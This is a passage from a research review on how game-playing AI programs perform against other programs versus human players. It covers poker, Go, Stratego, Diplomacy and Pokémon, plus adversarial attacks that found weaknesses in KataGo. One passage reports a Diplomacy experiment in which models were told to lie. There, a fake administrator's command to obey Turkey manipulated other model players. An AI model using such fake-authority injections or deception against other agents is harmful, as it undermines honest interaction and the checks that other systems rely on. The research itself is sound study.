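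*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War to study which training opponents prepare a program for human-written ones. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, proposed changes to programs, and a search procedure kept the versions that survived longest. In the first experiment, each program evolved against a single human-written opponent. For 96% of the 294 human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program beat or drew with only 28% of them, because it had specialised in its own training opponent.

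In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues started from a human program and evolved a series of new ones, each against the winners of earlier rounds. The later programs did better against human programs they hadn't trained against, and one beat 80% of a set of 317 such programs. Training against all the earlier winners instead of only the latest one reduced three-way cycles by 77%. This matches what Kempinski and colleagues found in Colonel Blotto.

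Training against machine-made opponents can therefore prepare a program to face human-made ones, if the pool is varied enough. The evidence comes from Core War, a two-player contest, and the human-written programs could not be revised in response to the evolved ones. An active player who lost to an evolved program would study it and write a counter.

#### The delivery auction

In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis (2025) tested model-written programs in a game closer to ordinary business. Two delivery companies, each with two vehicles, bid for 50 parcels, one at a time. The lower bidder gets the parcel and is paid its bid. After the auction, each company plans its routes and pays for the distance driven, and the company with the larger profit wins.

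A parcel costs little to deliver if a vehicle is already passing its pickup and delivery addresses. A good program therefore accounts for parcels that have not yet come up for bidding, and may bid below cost early on to secure a useful route. It can also use the rival's past bids to estimate what the next parcel would cost the rival to deliver.

The pool contained 57 programs. Students on a 2020 postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, wrote 12 of them, before language models could have helped. Laboratory staff wrote five simple baselines. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 wrote ten each in response to several kinds of prompt. The programs played 38,304 matches on simplified road maps of four countries.

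Student programs took the top five places, and the best of them won 96.6% of its matches. Thirty-three of the 40 model-written programs and four of the 12 student programs finished below a baseline that estimates the average cost of ten made-up parcels and bids that amount every time. Programs by GPT-5 came sixth and seventh, winning about 85% of their matches, just ahead of the next two student programs.

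Six of GPT-5's ten programs finished above the fixed-bid baseline, compared with one of DeepSeek's and none from the other two models. The three models other than GPT-5 therefore account for most of the headline figure of 33 out of 40, and GPT-5 was already competitive with good student work.

Danassis also chose the student programs for their performance, taking the eight best from the class's knockout tournament and four more that did well against the baselines. The students had worked on them for two or three weeks alongside their other courses. Danassis reported errors back to the models until their programs ran properly, and started again when a model could not fix a bug. But the student programs ran as submitted, and every crash counted as a loss. One crashed 184 times in 1,344 matches.

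One type of prompt tested whether self-play helps a model improve its program. Danassis ran the model's program against itself, gave the model the scores and asked whether it wanted to change anything. GPT-5's two revised programs averaged 85 wins out of 112 per tournament, compared with 79 for its two unrevised ones. The other three models' revised programs won less often than their unrevised ones (63 against 66 for Gemini, 32 against 46 for Claude and 28 against 46 for DeepSeek). With two programs in each group, chance could explain much of this. Self-play scores also contain little information about how other companies bid, so a lack of improvement is not surprising.

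In a further test, Danassis gave GPT-5 Pro the full code of the winning student program and asked it to make any changes needed to win the tournament. The revised program came tenth, averaging 90 wins per tournament compared with 108 for the original.

These comparisons all use models from 2025, and AI systems have since improved quickly at competitive programming. Danassis mentions that an OpenAI system came second to a human at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, in a contest to write the best program for guiding robots across a grid. In 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system had beaten every human at an AtCoder contest. The result suggests that current models would do better at route planning, a large part of the delivery game. It is less informative about bidding, because the programs in such contests do not play against one another and nobody has to predict an opponent.

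### Finding a pattern over many rounds

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that several models did better than people in a game where players learn about their opponent as they play. They used existing records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs, or bots. They then had four models play 20 games against each of the same 15 bots, with instructions based on those given to the people. A win was worth three points, a draw zero, and a loss minus one.

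Some of the bots followed a fixed rule nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered the move they predicted. A player who worked out how a bot behaved could exploit it. The human players knew that each bot's strategy was fixed but not what it was.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the bots with fixed rules. Most of their advantage came from games against two of the harder bots, against which people did little better than chance. Against the hardest bot, neither people nor models did much better than chance. The three models also reached their best win rates sooner, although people eventually reached similar rates. The open-weight model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

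To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The program for people kept a single tally of how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept a separate tally for each preceding move, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed tally.

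Suppose a bot always follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so a single tally of its moves shows nothing unusual. A separate tally for each preceding move reveals the rule within a few rounds. Keeping separate tallies would explain why the models did better against the harder bots. But the programs only describe behaviour, and the models may choose their moves in some other way.

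The result is a clear change from earlier models. In a similar ten-round game, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. The new result also suggests that the poor Blotto entries do not reflect a general inability to reason about opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors games, a model saw the result of every move and could correct a wrong guess, whereas in the Blotto tournaments it had to guess what hundreds of strangers would do and received no feedback.

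The human players also differed. People who enter a strategy contest for a prize have chosen to spend time on the problem, while participants in a psychology study may lose interest well before round 300. Wang and colleagues note that their data describe average behaviour and that expert players would probably model their opponents in more detail.

All the opponents in this study were bots, which do not change their rule when they start losing. Both people and models generally won less often against the bots that tried to predict them. This may be because the players did not consider that an opponent might be modelling them, since none of the fitted programs allowed for this. Because it used only bots as opponents, the study measured how quickly models find an opponent's habits but did not test whether people could find habits in the models. Models may well have such habits, since even the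 strongest ones in GENSTRAT seldom randomised when they should have.

### Diplomacy and the habits of a pool

Unlike the games so far, the board game Diplomacy requires players to fit in with their opponents' habits as well as exploit them. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. An attack often succeeds only if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player, so success depends on temporary cooperation among rivals. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves.

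Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this game entirely by self-play, with no records of human games. They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and almost the same rules. DORA played it better than people, as the minimax theorem would lead one to expect in a two-player zero-sum game.

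Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA for the full game of Diplomacy and mixed it with programs that had learned from human games. When one DORA joined six of the human-like programs, it did poorly. When one human-like program joined six copies of DORA, it did extremely poorly. Each kind of program looked stronger when it held most of the seats. The researchers took this as evidence that the game has several equilibria, and that self-play had led DORA to one that people do not use.

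Paquette and colleagues (2019) had seen a similar reversal. Self-play training made their Diplomacy program stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people. A test that used only self-play opponents would have shown steady progress while the program became less suited to playing with people.

These results come from shared conventions. A person might move a unit away from a border to show peaceful intentions, or support a neighbour's attack in the hope of getting help later. Such a move works only if the other player understands it. Copies of the same program can develop their own signals, which may mean nothing to a human player or even look like threats, and more self-play doesn't solve this problem. Language is an extreme case, because two programs that learned to communicate only with each other would have no reason to use English.

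Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this by keeping self-play close to human play. They first trained a network to predict which moves people would make. During self-play, a program then tried to maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ),

where π is the program's strategy, u(π) is its expected score and τ is the predicted human strategy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's move probabilities depart from the human ones. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from them. With a large λ the program plays much as people do, and with a λ near zero it simply plays for the best score.

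Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 0.1 more in expected score. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses B about 23% of the time; with λ = 0.01, it does so almost always. The program thus keeps to human habits unless it has enough to gain by departing from them.

The 2022 method models the other players with a range of λ values, some of them high, and gives the program itself a low one. The program therefore computes strong replies to opponents who behave roughly like people. Bakhtin and colleagues found that an easier method, starting self-play from a network trained on human games and then letting it run freely, still drifted away from strategies that work with people.

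Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in an Elo ranking of all participants. This result comes from games against actual people trying to win, unlike the evidence on DORA in the full game.

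The anonymity limits what the tournament shows about adaptive opponents. Players did not know which of their six opponents was the program, so they could not easily study it over several games or agree to attack it first. They also could not negotiate with it, as people later did with Cicero, a Diplomacy program that exchanges written messages with other players.

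## Matches between AI systems and human players

The people who played Diplodocus did not know which of their opponents was the program. Players in an announced match, who know they are facing a program, can prepare, compare notes and repeat whatever works. Such matches are the most direct test of what games between programs suggested.

### Poker: Claudico and Libratus

In 2014 Tartanian7, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, won the Annual Computer Poker Competition at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, beating every other entrant by a statistically significant margin. In the spring of 2015 its successor, Claudico, played 80,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino against the professionals Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The organisers used every deal twice with the sides swapped, as Game Arena later did. In the Claudico match, the two hands were played at different tables.

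The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, and three of the four had a winning record. The big blind was 100 chips, so they won about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose about 75 big blinds over the same number of hands. The university called the match a statistical tie because the margin fell short of the usual 95% standard. Even if it was a tie, the successor to the best program of 2014 had shown no advantage over strong human players.

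Claudico's developers had computed a strategy for a limited set of bet sizes, and the program treated any other bet as one of those sizes. After an unusual bet, its figure for the pot could therefore be wrong. The professionals bet whatever amounts they liked, which exposed this weakness. Rival programs that also used a short list of standard bets would probably have exposed it less often.

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. Les and Kim returned with Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, and the four split $200,000 according to their results. Each evening they reviewed the day's hands together and agreed on bet sizes to try the next day. Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A margin that large had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of arising by luck alone.

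The professionals adapted their play during the match, but Libratus was changing too. Each night its computers calculated better replies to the bet sizes the professionals had been using, so a weakness seldom lasted long enough to exploit. The match therefore measured the program together with its nightly updates, and a fixed copy might have done worse in the later days.

Libratus had also beaten the leading earlier program before it played the professionals. Success against other programs therefore did not distinguish the system that lost to people from the one that clearly beat them.

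### Go: AlphaGo's three stones and Shin Jin-seo's two

Go players traditionally measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the games even.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In 2017 DeepMind also reported that its latest version was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee. DeepMind cautioned that this margin came from games between versions of AlphaGo and did not carry over to human opponents, so it did not show that the new version could beat Lee with a three-stone handicap. A program that trains against its own earlier versions may learn to punish mistakes that are peculiar to them, and its advantage would be smaller against a professional who doesn't make those mistakes.

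In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a handicap match in Seoul against the open-source program KataGo. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from the Go teaching site Go Magic, explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The organisers therefore gave Shin two stones and extra time, hoping to give both sides a roughly equal chance of winning.

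The Yangcheng Evening News report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes the conditions of Shin's games against KataGo. Two stones are worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly, resigning after 245 moves. He opened the second with a long, well-studied sequence that settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan but that midway through the game he had thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. In the deciding game, KataGo opened differently, both sides avoided any large fight, and Shin won by 11.5 points.

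Several headlines left out the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reads as if people had caught up with Go programs, but Shin won with a two-stone start. People had also already beaten KataGo without a handicap, by using a weakness that a computer search had found. After the first game, the headline of 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, stated that ten years after Lee Sedol, Shin could not get past the AI either, but not that KataGo had won despite starting about 17 points behind. The headline of 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, did include the two stones.

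Three games give very little information about how often Shin would win. Two wins in three are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99%. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of three half the time, and a player with a 25% chance would do so about one time in six. The match shows that Shin can beat KataGo under these conditions, and it weakly suggests that the gap between them is not far from two stones when KataGo has 20 seconds a move. It can't show how either would do with other time limits.

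信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports computer estimates that Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. Such estimates assume that both sides will play as the Go program would. If 99% had been Shin's real chance in every game, the probability of his losing at least one of the three games would have been about 3%. DeepMind's caution applies here too, because a lead that is decisive between two copies of a program may be much less safe for a person.

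Knowing that the opponent is a program may also put human players at a disadvantage. The Yangcheng Evening News observed that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human player tends to assume it has already worked out the answer. Strong players therefore avoid fights and try to protect their handicap, even in positions where fighting might be better.

### Stratego: two programs that other programs could not tell apart

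In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret, then take turns moving them to try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, so a player can pass off a weak piece as a strong one. The game has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for anyone to compute how exploitable a good program is.

In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play using a method designed to approach an equilibrium. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their own self-play program, Ataraxos, against five of those eight.

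| Opposing program | DeepNash's wins (800 games each) | Ataraxos's wins (100 games each) |
|---|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 99.7% | 99% |
| Celsius | 98.2% | 98% |
| Celsius1.1 | 97.9% | 97% |
| PeternLewis | 99.9% | 98% |
| Vixen | 100% | 99% |

The two programs performed very differently against human opponents, although they look equally strong on these figures. Sokota and colleagues conclude that the older programs are useful only as a basic check that a new one works.

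DeepNash played 50 ranked games in April 2022 on Gravon, a website where people play Stratego. It won 42 of them, or 84%, which put it third in the site's rankings for that year and for all time. Perolat and colleagues considered this human expert-level play. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left Gravon by then and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

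DeepNash won 19 and lost 9 demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Its win rate there was 68%, compared with 84% against anonymous website players and over 97% against programs. The championship players were probably stronger, but they also knew they were playing an AI, and the records don't show how much each factor contributed to the lower win rate.

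In 2025, Sokota and colleagues arranged a match for Ataraxos that avoided most of the problems they had raised with the Gravon test. Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games over three weeks, with time between games to prepare. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he would know that a successful trick was worth repeating. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

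Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Sokota and colleagues calculate that if the games had been independent, an opponent no stronger than Niemeijer would have had less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing so well. They acknowledge that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he played. His learning should have helped him, which makes the result more impressive.

One player could have an unusual blind spot, so results against other players are also useful. Attendees at the 2025 world championship played 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos and won two. DeepNash's 68% came from the same kind of event two years earlier, so these two results give the fairest available comparison between the programs. The programs never played each other; Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

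Niemeijer had a longer chance to learn in Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that chose its moves without looking ahead, and lost by 26 to 21 with three draws. He then played 50 games against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way and had a similar style, and lost by 31 to 14 with five draws. Anything he had learned did not make up for the program's improvement, but the two series can't show how much it helped him.

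Ataraxos is also a small example of how a program can be misled by using its own network to simulate an opponent. When it looks ahead, it simulates both players with its trained network, and a mathematical penalty keeps its plan close to what that network would normally do. Without the penalty, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had without looking ahead. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had started to exploit quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

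### Diplomacy with conversation: Cicero

Cicero, released by Meta in 2022, added written negotiation to the strategic methods described in the previous section. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on human Diplomacy games, with a separate program that chose moves. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league, scored more than twice the human participants' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

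These results show that Cicero could win in games with people, which self-play training had not prepared DORA to do. They don't show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two, first in games between copies of Cicero and then in games with people.

The first experiment had 180 games, each with seven copies of Cicero. Three copies, chosen at random, could send messages, and the other four played in silence. In a third of the games, the three could write freely. In another third, only messages about moves got through, and in the rest, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old games. Meaningful messages made little difference. The better of the two conditions with meaningful messages added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval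 −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need conversation to beat its own copies. It is weaker evidence about people, because each talking copy could communicate with only two others, both of which already chose moves in the same way. People might be easier or harder to persuade than copies of Cicero, and an experiment with only copies can't show which.

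The games with people were therefore the more important test. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They asked each player to write down intended moves before negotiating, to mark messages that were lies, and to say which opponents seemed to be AI. They then compared the first plan with the final moves to see whether a message had changed a player's mind. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but entered Sweden instead after England asked it to, England's message counted as persuasive.

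Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players. But it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, and its messages dealt mainly with the next few moves rather than with building alliances. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that its strength came more from tactics than from communication.

The human players could reliably tell which opponent was Cicero, and it kept winning. The original 40 games could not have tested this, because nobody in them had been asked to look for a program. This result also limits what can be concluded from the wins about Cicero's social skill, because a player who moves well enough can win many games of Diplomacy while persuading few people.

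### Online ladders

Many online games have a ladder, a ranking system that pairs players of similar strength and adjusts their ratings after every game. Developers can enter a program and let it play hundreds of strangers without recruiting anyone.

In Generals.io, players raise armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture the opponent's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that beat one earlier program 13–0 in rated games and another 22–1 in unrated games, where a failed connection caused the loss. It came first in all ten weekly standings that covered its time on the ladder. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating, 32–18.

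The best human players won 26% and 36% of their games, while the earlier programs won essentially none. The program was still clearly stronger than either person, but its results against other programs would have overstated its lead over human players. Mithraaaa played 256 games, and so had far more opportunity to learn how the program played than Shin had with KataGo.

Both search programs and language models have played on Pokémon Showdown, a site for battles between teams of Pokémon. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a search program for the doubles format, in which each player brings four Pokémon from a team of six and both players choose their moves at the same time. The program learned first by imitating recorded human games and then by self-play. Yu designed it to aim for equilibrium play, partly because strong players had learned to beat an earlier program within a few games.

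Two versions of the program played 75 best-of-three sets each on the ladder in 2026. Their opponents had an average rating of about 1320 and were not told that they faced a program.

| | Standard version | Version with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Games between the two versions | 40.4% won | 59.6% won |
| Sets against people | 44 won, 31 lost | 45 won, 30 lost |
| Individual games against people | 53.1% won | 56.0% won |
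| Ladder rating at the end | 1376 | 1397 |
| Estimated win rate against a random ladder player | 73.7% | 71.9% |

Yu reports no noticeable advantage for the second version against people, but there could still be one. By the Elo formula, a version that wins 59.6% of its games against the first should raise the win rate against people from 53% to about 63%. The observed rise was 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the ladder games are consistent with both the full gain and no gain. Confirming an improvement against people takes many more games than noticing one in self-play.

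Opponents met the program up to three times in a row, which gave them some chance to adapt, but its win rate did not fall over those games. It also won 64% of its games in 83 private challenges from people who knew it was a program and received a summary of its strategy after every game. Those challengers chose to take part and may differ in skill from ladder players, so the two win rates are not directly comparable.

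A further test by Yu shows why an opponent's ability to adapt matters. A variant that used an ordinary search method instead of the equilibrium calculation played level with the original, winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. Yu then tested both against a reply computed from the player's strategy and the hidden information. The reply won 83.6% of its games against the ordinary search and 49.6% against the equilibrium version, a difference that the games between the two versions had not revealed.

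### General-purpose language models against people

Game Arena's poker and Werewolf rankings involve no people, and the live games described so far pitted people against purpose-built systems. There is less evidence on general-purpose language models in live play. One example is *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025), which used a language model in Pokémon Showdown to suggest moves, predict the opponent's replies and judge the resulting positions. A program built around the model looked a few turns ahead and chose the move with the best worst-case outcome.

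PokéChamp first played against other programs, using either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o, it beat an earlier language-model player, PokéLLMon, in 76% of games. Even with Llama, it outperformed PokéLLMon using GPT-4o, which suggests that the program around the language model contributed much of PokéChamp's strength.

PokéChamp then played 50 ladder games against people in September 2024 and reached a rating above 1300. Excluding the games it lost by running out of time, Karten and colleagues estimate a rating of 1300 to 1500, which would put it between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. This correction helps in judging the quality of its decisions, but its opponents did win those games under the normal clock.

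PokéLLMon won 49% of its games on the ladder, and its developers described it as matching human players. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* that this figure is weak evidence of skill, because the site pairs players of similar rating and almost everyone wins about half the time. A 49% win rate shows only that a player isn't too weak for the site to find it evenly matched opponents, and a rating is needed to show how strong it is.

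These language-model results are old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and a current model would probably play better in the same software. *Porimon* (2026) describes a newer language-model player for the game. It computes strength ratings from matches between players, so the ratings are relative to the players tested.

In Diplomacy, too, recent language models have been ranked by their games against another model. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. In their benchmark, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both from 2025, scored highest.

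A high score shows skill at beating Devstral-Small from a favourable position, because France is the easiest country to play and all six opponents were copies of that one small model. Human players would remember broken promises and might unite against a leader. Cicero faced such opponents, but o3's benchmark score does not show how well o3 would play against them.

Another experiment by Duffy and colleagues gives a reason for caution. A model playing Turkey, which every other country considered an enemy, had one round of negotiation to improve its relations. Copies of Mistral-Small played all the other countries. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which method to use, such as reasoning, apologising or lying, and ran 20 trials of each. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy.

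A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. A player that used this trick could look like a skilled diplomat in a ranking based only on games between models. A person who received the same message would probably ignore it or show it to the other players.

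## Deliberate searches for weaknesses

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo in July 2026. More than three years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, an AI researcher and expert Go player, gave a KataGo program a nine-stone start and still won, because he knew how to create a kind of position that the program misjudged.

A program trained to attack KataGo found the weakness, and people then learned to use it by studying that program's games. KataGo's self-play training had not revealed it, and the many players who used KataGo after its release in 2019 had apparently missed it too. The result therefore does not show that people find weaknesses that models miss.

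### How a program learned to beat KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries continuations. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo normally plays far better than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat an unchanging copy of KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

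The attacker's network started with random settings and learned from games against KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. Because a network that loses every game learns slowly, the researchers began with early versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

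Training the first attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A Go game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stones scattered across KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules in use, those stones cancelled KataGo's points there. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so this flaw matters little in ordinary play. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

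The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program. Training the new attacker took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and exposed a much more serious flaw.

In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Someone who had played for a few months might see how to save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

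David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel round, and the network may count the same points again. Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break the ring could greatly change KataGo's estimate, even when this hardly affected the real position.

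More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the flaw:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

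The attacker was bad at Go in general. After more than 2,300 public games on the online server KGS, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle runs from near the bottom of the skill range to the top, where Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top account predicts few cycles. In a pool of ordinary players, the attacker would have a very low rating, which would not show that it could beat KataGo.

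### From the program to people

The attacker did poorly against other strong programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted moves as if the opponent were KataGo, so the predictions were often wrong.

Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available on KGS at the time, and also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, lists six wins for Pelrine in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The trained attacker had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, though with Leela Zero searching up to 40,000 visits. Pelrine probably did better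 because the attacker had learned moves suited to KataGo, while Pelrine had understood the general idea and could adjust it to a new opponent.

Other people have since used the ring attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion of Pelrine's wins, one participant pointed to a successful attempt by a 5-kyu player, a mid-level amateur. KataGo had by then begun training on ring positions. Wu, posting in the discussion as lightvector, thought KataGo's newest network had improved a lot but would still lose to a player who set the trap many moves ahead.

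### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network when that network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The attacker's win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so the retrained attack was partly specific to the new network.

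Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which used networks that had trained on ring positions for a year or more. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

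| Defended program | Its visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

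The last figure is large because the transformer program had little training, and because the figure includes the training of the original attacker, which the researchers used as a starting point.

All of these attacks used rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find the variations much alike and equally easy to stop. The defended programs learned to handle each version used in their training but not the next one. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. A new attacker that had not taken part in those rounds still won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

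Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings. Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it will need to capture one back, but this rule makes that capture illegal. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, enough search for KataGo to play better than any person. It was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

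Tseng and colleagues mention another group's network, part convolutional and part transformer, that was more resistant to ring positions but still vulnerable. In August 2026, KataGo began moving its own self-play to transformer networks. Changing the design alone is unlikely to solve the problem, given what happened to the transformer program in the table. But unlike KataGo's networks, that program had never trained on ring positions, so the new networks may do better. KataGo's training site rates its networks by games against each other, which may slightly inflate the ratings, according to the site.

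#### How much a failed attack shows

A search for weaknesses can easily end too soon. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked. Tseng and colleagues also describe an attempt that started from a copy of KataGo's own network and did not improve in 50 million training steps, although the same target was beatable.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) measures this problem for a different attack, in which the attacker alters what a program observes. The researchers trained six defended programs and attacked each using one method with 432 different settings. The settings that did the most damage to one program were seldom the best against another. Testers should therefore try many settings against each program, including settings that failed against others.

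As in Yu's Pokémon test, an attacker can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in ordinary games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play *Legends of Code and Magic*, a two-player card game for programs. The programs were closely matched against each other, but their results against attackers trained to exploit them were 28 points apart. The researchers trained only one attacker per program, so some of that gap could be because one training run went better than the other.

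### OpenAI Five and the poker programs

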